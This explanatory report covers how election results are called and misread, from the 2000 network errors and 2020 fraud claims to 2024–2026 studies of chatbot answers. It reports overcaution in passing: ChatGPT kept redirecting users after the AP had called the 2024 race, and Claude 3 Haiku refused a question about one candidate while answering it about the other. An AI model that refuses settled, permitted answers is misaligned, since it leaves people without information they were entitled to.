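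However, the shared data alone would have been enough to cause the mistake. Mitofsky said that he would have named Bush without hearing anybody else's call, and the numbers he had supported that call. VNS's record also encouraged trust, since it had projected about 545 races since 1993 and got one wrong. In CBS's review, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, named overconfidence in the system as the underlying problem, according to Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda*. The desks all made the same mistake because they relied on the same source, and competition probably kept them from pausing to check.

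*The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls*, a study of the broadcasts, concludes that the networks largely failed to tell viewers that they shared a supplier. They gave the impression that five separate investigations had reached the same answer. If five desks each ran an independent one-in-200 risk of error, the chance of all five being wrong about the same race would be one in 320 billion. When one faulty input can mislead them all, the chance is much nearer to one in 200, and the fifth call adds almost no evidence to the first.

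A memory card from a precinct where about 200 people had voted helped lead the television networks to call the presidency for Bush within twelve minutes. Newspaper websites repeated the result, and Gore phoned Bush to concede. The AP's editors, who had better figures, felt "extremely lonely". Meyer argued that from then on Democrats could not shake off the appearance of trying to steal the election. He is a commentator and offers no survey to support this, but it is a plausible account of how a call can still influence people after it is withdrawn.

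### How far the likeness to AI systems goes

Several chatbots could name the same wrong winner if they all retrieved one faulty feed, or different web pages that had copied one report. A user who compared two chatbots would take their agreement as confirmation, much as viewers did when they changed channels in 2000. If each answer named its source, the user could see that both relied on the same count.

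The comparison fails in other respects. The desks of 2000 did correct arithmetic on wrong numbers, but a chatbot can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct ones. These mistakes may vary between chatbots or conversations, in which case someone who asked twice would at least notice the disagreement. Chatbot companies also do not race to announce a winner to the same audience, and a private answer is unlikely to make a candidate concede.

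A chatbot that receives only vote totals, without the AP's race calls, has less protection against bad totals than the networks had. ABC had Achen to question the numbers on the screen, though it overruled him. The chatbot may pass on a bad total that no analyst has checked.

### What the networks changed

Konner's panel accused television news of staging "a collective drag race on the crowded highway of democracy". It recommended that networks:

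- use exit polls only for analysis
- call a state only from counted votes, after all its polls had closed
- check every available source before a call
- pay for a second source of data

The panel accepted that this would delay the results, and the public seemed willing to wait. In a Pew poll nine days after the election, 87 percent wanted networks to stop predicting winners before officials had counted the votes.

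The networks soon adopted the rule on closing times. Under a 1985 understanding with Congress, they had waited only until the great majority of a state's polls had closed, so the first call for Gore had not broken that understanding. Konner's panel found no convincing evidence that early calls reduce turnout, though some members of Congress believed that voters in the Panhandle had stayed at home.

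CBS promised to set tougher criteria for the closest races, check against several vote counts, and regularly explain to viewers how it makes calls, according to CBS News' *Election Night*. CNN said it would stop using exit polls to call close races, PBS NewsHour (2001) reported. ABC banned television sets from its decision-desk room so its analysts would no longer see rivals' calls. Tauzin promised to fight any attempt to legislate on news content, and Congress never passed the uniform national closing time that the networks wanted.

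Television coverage was still cautious on election night in 2004, when the American Journalism Review (AJR) described it as unusually tentative. But exit polls remained part of race calls, and the networks did not build the second source. Their threats to leave VNS faded after the hearing, according to TVWeek's *No bombshells drop at House hearing* (2001). VNS broke down in 2002 despite an overhaul that had cost millions of dollars, as Ritea reported in AJR, and its owners then dissolved it.

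Next TV's *Let AP Call the Election Shots* pointed out that the networks again had no second source when the AP took over the count. Linda Mason, a CBS executive who had helped write the network's review, said exit polling had never had a backup either and asked, "So why should we start now?"

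## How did the slow count of 2020 become a story of fraud?

The partial counts in 2020 were mostly accurate and the networks named the right winner, unlike in 2000, when wrong figures led them to name the wrong one. Yet Donald Trump and many of his supporters treated the 2020 count itself as proof of a stolen election.

### A shift that people had predicted

Curiel, Stewart and Williams (2021) found in *The Blue Shift in the 2020 Election* that Joe Biden gained one percentage point nationally after the Thursday morning following the election, almost exactly what Hillary Clinton had gained in 2016. But the shifts varied much more between states than in 2016. After that Thursday, Biden's share of the two-party vote rose by 10.3 points in Alaska, while Trump's rose by 3.3 points in New Jersey. These figures exclude election night and Wednesday, when the shifts that most people remember were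 under way.

The shift was large in some states because Democrats and Republicans no longer used postal ballots at fairly similar rates, as they had in earlier presidential elections. In 2020 Trump spent months claiming, without proof, that postal voting would lead to widespread fraud, and the parties' use of it diverged sharply.

Pennsylvania and Wisconsin did not let officials process postal ballots before election day, so their first totals came mainly from in-person votes. Michigan allowed ten hours of processing on the Monday before, which helped little. Three hours after most of its polls closed, Michigan had reported 41 percent of its vote, and Wayne County, which contains Detroit, had reported almost nothing. At about 6 a.m. on Wednesday, Biden had 47.7 percent of the Michigan vote and needed 59.3 percent of the rest. Officials then reported ballots that heavily favoured him, and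 by 9 a.m. he had passed 50 percent. Russell Ramsland, who ran a security firm, argued in court papers that spikes in the early-morning totals were evidence of tampering.

The Philadelphia Inquirer had explained in January 2020 how a Republican could lead in Pennsylvania on election night and still lose. In August the data firm Hawkfish named this pattern the "red mirage", and Politico, NBC News and Reuters warned their audiences about it. But Curiel and colleagues note that many Republican leaders, encouraged by Trump, were also saying before the election that a drawn-out count would prove fraud.

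### Pennsylvania and the victory claim

| Time | Lead in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 4 November, 2 a.m. | Trump by more than 701,000 |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Trump by 590,000 |
| Friday 6 November, early morning | Trump by 18,000 |
| Friday, shortly before 9 a.m. | Biden narrowly ahead |
| Saturday 7 November, afternoon | Biden by more than 34,000 |
| Final result | Biden by 80,555 |

Trump's lead in Pennsylvania shrank because the postal votes heavily favored Biden. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The ‘blue shift’ in Pennsylvania meant a 14-point swing* (2020), Trump won about 65 percent of the in-person votes, while Biden had won 76 percent of the postal votes counted by that Friday and Trump 23 percent. Every 100 postal ballots therefore cut Trump's lead by 53 votes on average, and about 1.3 million would erase a lead of 701,000. The state had sent voters more than 2.5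 million postal ballots, and officials had counted only half that number by Wednesday morning, according to a timeline in TribLive, so the lead was consistent with a very close race.

At about 2 a.m., Trump said at the White House, "Frankly, we did win this election," and promised to go to the Supreme Court. He also said he was "up 690,000 votes in Pennsylvania", TribLive reported. That number was roughly right, but he treated a lead as a victory. Slodysko (2020), in *Presidential race too early to call*, reported for the AP that night that his claim to have won did not match the results. The AP had by then called states worth 225 electoral votes for Biden and 213 for Trump, and a candidate needs 270 to win.

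On Wednesday afternoon more than a million postal ballots were still uncounted, and Biden was winning about 78 percent of those counted. Less than an hour after those figures appeared, Trump's son Eric tweeted that his father had won the state.

### Arizona, where the shift went the other way

Fox News called Arizona for Biden just before midnight Eastern time, when he was nine points ahead. The AP followed at 2:50 a.m. It had counted 80 percent of the expected vote, and Biden led by five points, or roughly 130,000 votes, according to Global News' *Here's why the AP called Arizona for Joe Biden* (2020). NBC, ABC, CBS and CNN waited until 12 November. By then the lead was just over 10,000 votes, about the same as the final margin.

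Biden led by five points with 80 percent of the vote counted, so Trump had to win the remaining fifth by 20 points to catch up. He won it by 18 to 19 points.

In Michigan Public's *AP Explains Calling Arizona For Biden Early, Before It Got Very Close* (2020), the AP's political editor, David Scott, said he would make the same call again. Sally Buzbee, its executive editor, said the AP's analysis never suggested that Trump would catch up. She also acknowledged that the call had relied partly on past patterns, and that the ballots counted after election day were less Democratic than in recent Arizona elections. The desk had therefore misjudged the outstanding ballots, and Biden's lead was just big enough to hold anyway. The call was correct, but such a narrow win is poor evidence that Trump had "no path to victory" at 2:50 a.m.

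Arizona also fits the fraud story poorly. Trump's supporters saw late-counted ballots as suspicious in Pennsylvania, but late-counted ballots nearly won him Arizona.

### The call on 7 November

The AP declared Biden the winner of the presidency at 11:26 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 7 November, according to its *Calling the 2020 presidential race state by state*. In Pennsylvania, the deciding state, Biden led by about 34,000 votes with roughly 62,000 postal ballots left to count, PBS reported. Trump needed 77 percent of those ballots to catch up (1/2 + 34,000/124,000), but Biden had won about 75 percent of the postal ballots counted since Wednesday, according to the Star Tribune's *Why AP called the 2020 election for Joe Biden*. Biden's lead of 0.51 points was also just outside the half-point margin that triggers an automatic recount.

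The networks' call for Biden on 7 November was early by the strictest standard. Curiel, Stewart and Williams calculated that ten states still had enough uncounted ballots that day for Trump to win them in theory, and that he was not mathematically beaten in Pennsylvania until 12 days after its polls closed. If the networks had waited for enough states to certify their results, they would have named Biden on 7 December. Waiting would have removed a small risk of error, but no decision desk would have answered Trump's claim for another month.

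### Antrim County: a wrong total that officials really published

Antrim is a small Republican county in northern Michigan. At 4:09 on the morning after the election, its computer produced a report that showed Biden winning there by more than 3,000 votes. The county posted the report on its website and corrected it over the following days.

| Results published | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 7,769 | 4,509 |
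| 5 November | 7,289 | 9,783 |
| 6 November (presidential totals then final) | 5,960 | 9,748 |

The computer scientist J. Alex Halderman investigated the Antrim County incident at the request of Michigan's secretary of state and attorney general. *The Antrim County 2020 Election Incident* (Halderman, 2022) begins its explanation with a school board race. In October the county found that the ballot for the village of Central Lake listed the wrong school district, and the correction added one blank line for a write-in candidate.

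The election software numbers every choice on every ballot in sequence, going through the townships in alphabetical order. One extra line in Central Lake therefore raised the number of every later choice by one. The county loaded the new list into its central computer, but most of its scanners still had the old one. A scanner might record a vote for Trump as choice 970, which the central computer, using the new list, would then read as a vote for Biden.

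The computer left out most votes for Biden, who was listed first on the ballot. It counted Trump's votes as Biden's and those of the Libertarian candidate, Jo Jorgensen, as Trump's. In Forest Home township, where Trump had beaten Biden by 753 votes to 610, the error gave Biden about 753 votes and Trump about 19. Halderman applied this shift to the final results of the affected precincts and came within 13 votes of the county's first totals for Biden and Trump.

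Staff had warnings that night when three of the 18 memory cards would not load, and they typed in those results from the scanners' printouts. Halderman points out that the wrong totals looked less strange because the hand-entered precincts were correct. Complaints arrived at about 8:15 a.m., and the county took the results down. The second set of totals was also wrong, because staff had counted three precincts twice.

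Ramsland's firm then obtained a court's permission to examine the equipment and reported that its maker, Dominion Voting Systems, had deliberately designed it to create fraud. Trump cited the report repeatedly, and it formed the basis of a draft executive order that would have told the secretary of defense to seize voting machines.

A hand count of the paper ballots confirmed the presidential result, which is the strongest evidence against the firm's theory. Halderman worked under contract to the state, but others can test his explanation against the data, and he reproduced both the wrong and the right totals from the scanners' records. Some of his findings were unfavorable to officials. The county had certified results with typing errors that affected about 2.6 percent of votes, and a local ballot question on a marijuana shop may have been decided wrongly by a single vote.

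Michigan's secretary of state explained within days that a clerk's mistake had caused the error in Antrim County. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the explanation made no difference to people who had already made up their minds. One of its interviewees argued that if the mistake had not happened there, believers would have found another county, because Trump and his party had spent months preparing people to believe claims of fraud.

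### "Deleted" votes in the Edison feed

On 12 November Trump tweeted that Dominion had "deleted 2.7 million Trump votes nationwide". He was quoting One America News, a television network that supported him. Funke and Putterman (2020), in *Trump's tweet about 2.7 million deleted votes is baseless*, traced the figure to a thread on TheDonald.win, a message board for his supporters, and to a user whose account was five days old.

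The data were real and came from a file on the New York Times website that supplied its election graphics with figures from Edison Research, which counted votes for the television networks. Each entry gave a state's total vote and each candidate's share, rounded to three decimal places. The user multiplied the total by the share to get each candidate's votes, looked for moments when Trump's votes fell, and added up the drops.

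Rounding alone can produce such a fall. Suppose a state has counted 6.58 million votes, about as many as Pennsylvania had by that Friday, and then adds 1,000 more, 400 of them for Trump.

| Total votes | Trump's real votes | Real share | Share in the feed | Votes the method gives Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,580,000 | 3,267,000 | 49.6505% | 0.497 | 3,270,260 |
| 6,581,000 | 3,267,400 | 49.6490% | 0.496 | 3,264,176 |

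Trump has gained 400 votes, but the method shows him losing 6,084. Rounding also produces false gains, which the user left out of the sum. Lead Stories (2020), a fact-checking site, repeated the calculation and found that Biden had "lost" about 1.2 million votes the same way, and Trump 2.5 million. The claim that 941,000 Trump votes were deleted in Pennsylvania also fails, since the 14 counties there that used Dominion machines produced only 1.3 million votes in total, according to Dominion Voting Systems.

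Some of the falls were mistakes in the feed. On election night, someone transposed the two candidates' votes in Armstrong County, Pennsylvania, which moved 19,958 votes from Trump's state total to Biden's on CNN's screen. The feed soon restored the right figures. Nearly three weeks later, a website ran a video of the switch as proof that Dominion had stolen votes on live television, though Dominion had not supplied the figures on the screen. A CNN source explained the error the next day, as Tereszcuk (2020) reported in *Dominion Was NOT 'Caught Red Handed Stealing Votes on Live TV'*.

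*Claims of Irregularities in NYT's Edison Election Data*, a discussion on the website Metabunk, matches this switch to two entries in the feed, 68 seconds apart. Calculated from the rounded shares, the switch is about 17,900 votes, roughly 8 percent of the 221,000 that Trump tweeted had been switched in Pennsylvania.

Real drops in vote totals were rare. Curiel and colleagues found them in 158 entries in the state data, or 0.11 percent. An earlier version of their work gave a rate of 0.014 percent for the feed.

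Accurate data from 2020 still circulate as evidence of fraud. In 2024 people shared a real election-night screen from 2020 that showed Trump at 57 percent in Pennsylvania with 77 percent of the vote counted, and PolitiFact explained the late shift again. Statistical arguments about election results have also spread beyond Trump's supporters. According to Spotlight PA (2026), an activist group is using contested work by the political scientist Walter Mebane to question Trump's 2024 win in Pennsylvania. South Korean politicians cited Mebane's analysis to allege fraud in 2020, and other political scientists later found those claims flawed.

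### What *The Long Fuse* found

*The Long Fuse*, published by the Election Integrity Partnership in March 2021, is the most detailed account of how claims of fraud spread. The partnership brought together the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the research company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. About 120 people worked on the project, according to the University of Washington (2021).

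Analysts opened a "ticket" for each suspected case of false or misleading information about voting. Some tickets came from their own monitoring and others from outside partners. Several tiers of analysts then examined each ticket, traced where the claim had spread and shared their findings. The project also compared 15 social media platforms' rules on four kinds of content: interference with voting procedures, discouraging people from voting, encouraging fraud, and false claims that undermine the results.

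Of the tickets that analysts processed, 72 percent concerned content delegitimising the results. This is a share of the cases that analysts and their partners chose to log, so it does not measure how much of the election material on social media was false or how many people believed it.

Claims spread in two directions. Some began with ordinary people who posted about a real incident, such as discarded ballots. Influencers and partisan outlets combined these posts into a larger story of a stolen election, which mainstream media often reported once it was big enough. Other claims started with politicians and influencers, and their followers repeated them. The Edison claim spread in both directions, from a new account on a message board to the president within days, and then from him to his followers.

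The incidents were often real, but people gave them a false motive, exaggerated their effect, or changed the date or place. Most repeat spreaders were verified accounts belonging to partisan outlets, influencers and politicians, including Trump and his family, and they promoted one another's posts on several platforms. Material that one platform removed reappeared on others, so a platform that acted alone had a limited effect. Fact-checks had mixed results. Some drew attention to the claims they corrected, and others addressed stories that no evidence could disprove.

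*The Long Fuse* describes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when a mob tried to stop the certification of Biden's win, as the culmination of months of such claims. The ticket data support the account that separate incidents merged into one story, which then drew people to a rally. They cannot distinguish the influence of online posts from that of the president's own speeches.

### Which steps could AI make cheaper?

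The fraud story did not require generative AI. Antrim County's own website showed the wrong total, the results feed was genuine, and one person did the arithmetic with a short script. The story reached its audience through accounts that millions of people already followed, and AI does not easily supply such an audience.

Generative AI most obviously helps people who want evidence of fraud by supplying footage. In 2020 they had to wait for an incident and then misdescribe it, but now they can generate a clip of discarded ballots in whichever county is still counting. But an investigator can show that a fabricated event never happened, whereas nobody could deny that Antrim County had published the wrong winner.

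Analysis also takes less work with generative AI. A language model can write a script like the one that turned the Edison feed into a claim of 2.7 million missing votes, and add charts and a professional-looking report. Anyone could also use the model to check the method and find the rounding error. Lead Stories had to work through a fresh copy of the data in a spreadsheet and question the Times and Edison to do that.

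The last step is answering people who ask whether such a claim is true. In 2020 they could search the web or wait for a fact-checker, and the explanation of the Armstrong switch appeared three weeks after the broadcast. A chatbot replies within seconds, but on the morning of 4 November 2020, before Antrim took its results down, a chatbot that had consulted the county's official page would have reported that Biden was ahead there.

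## What do chatbots answer when asked who won?

The right answer to "who won?" changes as an election proceeds. While people are still voting, nobody has won. A few hours later one candidate may be ahead, by the next morning the AP may have called the race, and weeks after that officials certify the result. A chatbot that gives the same answer throughout will be wrong for part of that time.

| Stage | Correct answer | Likely mistake |
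|---|---|---|
| Polls are open | Nobody has won, and voting ends at a stated time | Naming a winner from a forecast or an earlier election |
| Officials are counting and nobody has called the race | There is no winner yet. X leads by a stated margin, with a stated share of the expected vote counted at a stated time | Turning the lead into a win |
| Some news organisations have called the race and others have not | X, according to the organisations that made the call, while the others are waiting | Presenting the race as settled |
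| All the main organisations have called the race | X has won, according to those organisations, and certification is still to come | Refusing to name the winner |
| The organisations that made a call withdraw it | The race is open again | Repeating the withdrawn call |
| Officials have certified the result | X won, with the certified totals | Refusing, or quoting election-night totals |

The third stage can last for days, as it did in Arizona in 2020. Until the last network called the state, an accurate reply had to say which organisations had called it and which had not.

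Chatbots are right to decline to say who won while the outcome is unknown, but declining is a mistake once the race has been called. From election day in 2024, ChatGPT responded to requests for results by directing people to news sources such as the AP and Reuters or to their election board. OpenAI (2024) reports that about two million responses included that message on election day and the day after. The AP called the presidential race early on 6 November, and anyone who received only a redirect after that had to go elsewhere for a fact that news sites were already reporting.

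Perplexity, whose chatbot searches the web before it answers, opened an election hub in 2024 with live vote counts from the AP. A page like that can display the AP's figures without a language model rewriting them. When a user types a question, however, the model composes the reply and could misstate the figures.

### Answers from memory

A chatbot that answers without looking up current information may say that it does not know the result, claim that the election has not happened yet, or name the candidate favored in the articles it was trained on.

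Research on voting rules shows that chatbots' answers depend heavily on whether they search the web. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten states. They asked the questions in June 2026, in English and in Spanish. When a chatbot cited no source, probably because it had not searched the web, only a third of its answers about voting rules were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

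The largest study of what models answer about an election's outcome is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). It tested 12 models, some with a web search tool, almost every day from July to November 2024 on more than 12,000 prompts, made from 573 questions and 22 variations on their wording. The questions covered the popular vote, the electoral college and exit polls, among many other subjects.

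Many of the models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues asked each model to predict how all voters would answer an exit-poll question, and how Harris voters, Trump voters and Biden voters would each answer it. Together, these predictions imply how many voters the model expects each candidate to have.

An invented example with two candidates shows the method. Suppose a model predicts that 20 percent of Harris voters, 80 percent of Trump voters and 48 percent of all voters will call the economy poor. If x is Trump's share of the vote, then 80x + 20(1 − x) = 48, so x is 46.7 percent, which implies a Harris win. Suppose the same model predicts 30, 75 and 55 percent for the same three groups on a question about immigration. Then 75x + 30(1 − x) = 55, so x is 55.6 percent, which implies a Trump win.

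Cen and colleagues found this kind of contradiction in the real answers, where the same model implied a Harris win on some exit-poll questions and a Trump win on others. Models could therefore refuse to name a winner and still give numbers that pointed to one, but those numbers were not a consistent forecast.

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used the same data to check the models' exit-poll figures against real surveys. They compared nine model set-ups with five polls from the summer and autumn of 2024 on whether voters had a favourable opinion of each candidate. Every set-up overestimated Harris's popularity. The median prediction was about 60 percent favourable, about 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two versions of GPT-4 predicted more than 80 percent. Errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Web access did not consistently improve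 the predictions.

The comparison shows that a model will supply precise but wrong percentages for a survey that has not yet taken place. A user who asks for exit-poll results at 3 p.m. on election day, when the real figures are under embargo, could receive plausible but invented numbers. Because the benchmark was pre-election polling, the comparison does not show how far the models were from the actual exit poll.

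Refusals were also uneven. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, declined to estimate Harris's favourability but answered the same question about Trump. Someone who asked about both candidates might have seen this as bias.

Chatbots have also failed on an election that ended years earlier, which they should be able to answer from memory. The Washington Post found in the summer of 2024 that Amazon's assistant Alexa could not correctly name the winner of the 2020 election, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* (2024). Earlier that year, the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson tested five leading models on election questions, and half the answers were inaccurate. Companies have since replaced all of those models.

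### Answers from retrieved pages

A chatbot that retrieves pages inherits whatever is wrong with them, and it can also misread a page that is right.

The page a chatbot uses may be out of date. A chatbot that answered at 10 a.m. on the day after the 2020 election from a copy saved at 2 a.m. would have overstated Trump's lead in Pennsylvania by at least 111,000 votes, and nothing in the copy would have looked wrong. Old pages about voting rules have caused similar errors. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked six chatbots how long Arizona voters have to fix a signature problem on a postal ballot, five gave a deadline that the state had temporarily replaced.

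The page a chatbot relies on may also have been unreliable to begin with. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which journalists had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The journalists traced some of the errors to websites that AI had helped to write. ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it had relied on myvotega.com, whose owner called himself "just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him.

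CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts, but voters shouldn't rely on it* (2026) cites Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, as saying that campaigns now arrange their material so that chatbots will use it in their answers. A campaign that claims victory early has an obvious interest in getting chatbots to use that claim too, and in the first minutes after polls close there may be few other pages on the subject.

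A chatbot can misreport an accurate results page by describing the leading candidate as the winner. Google's results feature lists candidates by their share of the ballots counted so far, so the leader appears at the top whether or not the AP has called the race. Someone who glances at a table may make the same mistake, but the table shows the percentage counted, which a one-sentence chatbot reply can omit.

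Forecasts cause a related confusion because "projected winner" can mean either the candidate a forecaster expects to win or, on election night, the candidate for whom a television network has called the race. A chatbot that retrieves an October forecast on the evening of 3 November may repeat the phrase, and the user will think a network has called the race.

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, add a third kind of page. If a contract that pays one dollar when A wins costs 97 cents, traders put A's chance at about 97 percent. The price can reach that level before a decision desk calls the race, and a summary can easily turn "A has a 97 percent chance" into "A has won."

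A chatbot may also confuse an election with one from another year. Ohio voted for a senator in both 2024 and 2026. Someone who asks "who won the Senate race in Ohio?" on election night in 2026 means the second race, but far more pages describe the first, and their totals are final. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, placed the 2026 election in 2025 in 36 of its answers to de la Fuente and colleagues and used election dates from 2024 15 times. Meta's model twice put election day on 4 November 2026, a day late. Chatbots that misdate an upcoming election could also attach the wrong year to a result.

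Chatbots have at least as much trouble with place as with time. In the Washington Post test, 48 percent of the guides did not name the voter's congressional district, and 22 percent of those that did (about 11 percent of all the guides) named the wrong one. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrongly listed Wyoming's state treasurer and a candidate for superintendent of public instruction as rivals for the US Senate.

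A perfect results feed would not correct these mistakes. If a user asks who won "my district", the chatbot has to pick the district before it looks up the count, and if it picks the wrong one, its answer will be wrong even if the count is accurate. If a user asks about a race that does not exist, the feed will have no entry for it, and the chatbot may search the web instead.

### Does ChatGPT receive race calls or only counts?

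OpenAI's agreement with the AP runs through the 2028 general election and covers national, state and local races in major American cities. The AP's announcement, which Awesome Capital reproduces, calls the product "vote count results data". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes live vote counts available in ChatGPT after polls close for elections in the United States and Brazil. Neither description mentions race calls.

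However, David Scott, the AP's head of elections, said in the announcement that the agreement would help OpenAI tell people "who Americans have picked to lead the nation", which would require a winner as well as a total. The AP could easily send its calls to OpenAI, since it supplies them to other technology companies. Google's results feature, for example, displays the balance of power in Congress, including the seats the AP has called. But the public descriptions establish only that ChatGPT has the counts.

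A vote count without a race call shows only who is ahead. If ChatGPT searched the web to find out whether anyone had called the race, its answer would again be subject to the problems with retrieved pages, even though the vote figures came from the AP.

A finished count does not always identify a winner. Some elections require a majority, so a candidate can finish first and still have to win a run-off. In Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva came first with about 48 percent and went to a second round against Jair Bolsonaro. Maine and Alaska use ranked ballots for some offices, and the leader on first preferences can lose once officials redistribute the votes of eliminated candidates.

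Brazil is in other respects an easier case. Voters use electronic machines, and one national court adds up the results, publishes them and announces the winner, usually the same evening. A chatbot therefore has a count but no official winner for hours, compared with days in a close American race. But the lead can still change in that time. Bolsonaro led early in the 2022 run-off, and Lula overtook him after about two thirds of the votes had been counted.

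### What the 2026 studies measured

Surveys differ on how many people ask chatbots about elections. In a National Conference on Citizenship poll cited by Schaul and Duncan, two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. De la Fuente and colleagues cite surveys in which few voters knowingly turn to chatbots for politics. Part of the gap may come from people who use AI without realizing it, since about 60 percent of American adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

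Most of the research before the midterms tested whether chatbots could answer questions about how to vote. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 of the 20 questions were ordinary, such as whether voters need identification, and five contained a misleading claim. In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, 55 percent were accurate and complete.

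OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89 percent of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84 percent. xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 66 percent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64, and the models from DeepSeek and Meta scored slightly lower.

*AI and Elections* (2026), from the pro-democracy non-profit States United, gives a more favourable picture. Its researchers collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in the autumn of 2025 and found factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's. They found none in a second round of 402 answers in January and February 2026. But the two rounds used different questions and states, so improvement in the chatbots may not be the only reason the error rate fell to zero. An answer could also pass the accuracy check while leaving out important information. When the researchers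 asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT's list was incomplete 88.9 percent of the time.

In the largest study, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question seven AI services about 63 competitive races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

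These results are closer than they look. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 12 percent of answers in English were outdated or wrong, which is near Gardner's 13.9 percent, although the two teams used different questions and different sets of chatbots. The zero from States United comes from two of the better-performing chatbots answering a short list of basic questions. A fair estimate is that the main chatbots get about one in eight questions about voting procedures wrong in 2026. The rate for any one chatbot is less certain, partly because de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once and chose states with complicated or recently changed rules.

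The table shows how little of this work concerned results.

| Study | What it collected | Questions about results |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | 12 models, over 12,000 questions almost daily, July to November 2024 | Predictions of the outcome and of exit polls |
| Parikh and colleagues | Nine model set-ups from the same data | Predicted exit-poll answers about the candidates' popularity |
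| States United | 899 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI, September 2025 to February 2026 | How officials count results, but not who won |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 2,400 answers from six chatbots, June 2026 | None on who won. Some on claims of past fraud |
| Schaul and Duncan | Over 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots, published October 2026 | None |
| Gardner | 151,872 answers from seven services, to October 2026 | Projected winners, before the vote |

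Gardner does not give a separate error rate for the questions about projected winners. In October, the only correct answer to those questions was an accurate account of the forecasts.

Chatbots' error rates on voting procedures cannot be assumed to apply to election results. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told the Washington Post that chatbots struggle where information changes rapidly, but that voting rules don't change that way. Vote counts change every few minutes, which suggests chatbots will do worse on them. However, the AP publishes a single set of results, while thousands of local offices publish voting rules in their own formats. A chatbot with a direct feed of counts and race calls might therefore make fewer mistakes about who won than about where to vote.

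The questions with misleading claims are the most relevant to a contested count. One asked how anyone could know that postal ballots arriving in North Carolina after election day in 2020 "weren't manufactured after Election Day". The six chatbots rejected the misleading claim in 91 percent of English answers and endorsed it in about 1 percent.

De la Fuente and colleagues call this a best case because journalists had already published many corrections of the 2020 claims and each test conversation had only one question. The chatbots did worse on vaguer claims. Five of the six failed to refute one about illegal ballot collection in North Carolina. On election night, a false explanation of a late shift in the results is new, so a chatbot will find few corrections to retrieve, and a user who is convinced of fraud may keep pressing the chatbot.

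### The night of 3 November 2026

No published study appears to measure what ChatGPT (with its AP feed), Gemini, Google's AI answers, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI or Grok told people about the results on 3 and 4 November 2026. Nor does any appear to measure what these services told people during Brazil's election in October. Millions of people could have received wrong answers, or very good ones, with no public record of how often either happened.

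Innovating for the Public Good came nearest to measuring what chatbots answer when asked who won. It planned a last set of questions after the election about winners, legal disputes and final results, and Gardner expected to publish a third report in early November with more than 300,000 answers. If its figures on those questions become available, they would be the first of their kind. But a test that begins after the election would miss the hours when a partial count can mislead. Bode and Groome's (2026) overview of 19 November, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still lists AI's reliability among the fundamental open questions.

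The companies' actions before the election only hint at how their chatbots answered on election night. Around 2 February 2026, Google's AI began answering many election questions with just a list of links, whereas its answers had previously averaged 224.5 words. Such a list cannot name the wrong winner, but it leaves users to work out which link to trust. Written summaries came back on some days, so on election night Google's AI might have given one person links and another a summary.

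Claude had a banner that directed people to TurboVote, a service run by the non-profit Democracy Works. Anthropic and OpenAI both had agreements with Democracy Works, but it supplies information on how to vote, not on who won. Amazon told the Washington Post that Alexa draws on the AP, the polling site RealClearPolitics and the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Only the AP calls races, so the answer would depend on which source Alexa used.

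The companies' behaviour in October is a poor guide to their behaviour in November. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled voter guides after the Post contacted them, and Amazon paused the feature. Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts in models' answers during 2024, some without an announced update. Nobody can now test the chatbots as they were on election night, and Cen and colleagues gave this as a reason to collect answers on as many subjects as possible while an election is under way.

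### A test that would measure it

The missing test is not complicated. It would go as follows.

1. Before election day, choose 100 races. Include safe ones, close ones, some in states where a late shift is likely and some for offices that were also on the ballot two years earlier. Add a few races that do not exist, such as a Senate race in a state without one.
2. Write three fixed questions for each race: who won, who is ahead and with how much of the vote counted, and whether a named candidate has won. The named candidate should be the one likely to lead the early count.
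3. Put each question to six chatbots in a fresh conversation every ten minutes for 24 hours, starting an hour before the first polls close. Continue once a day until certification.
4. Save every answer with its time and the sources it cited.
5. Score the answers against the AP's log of vote counts, race calls and withdrawn calls.

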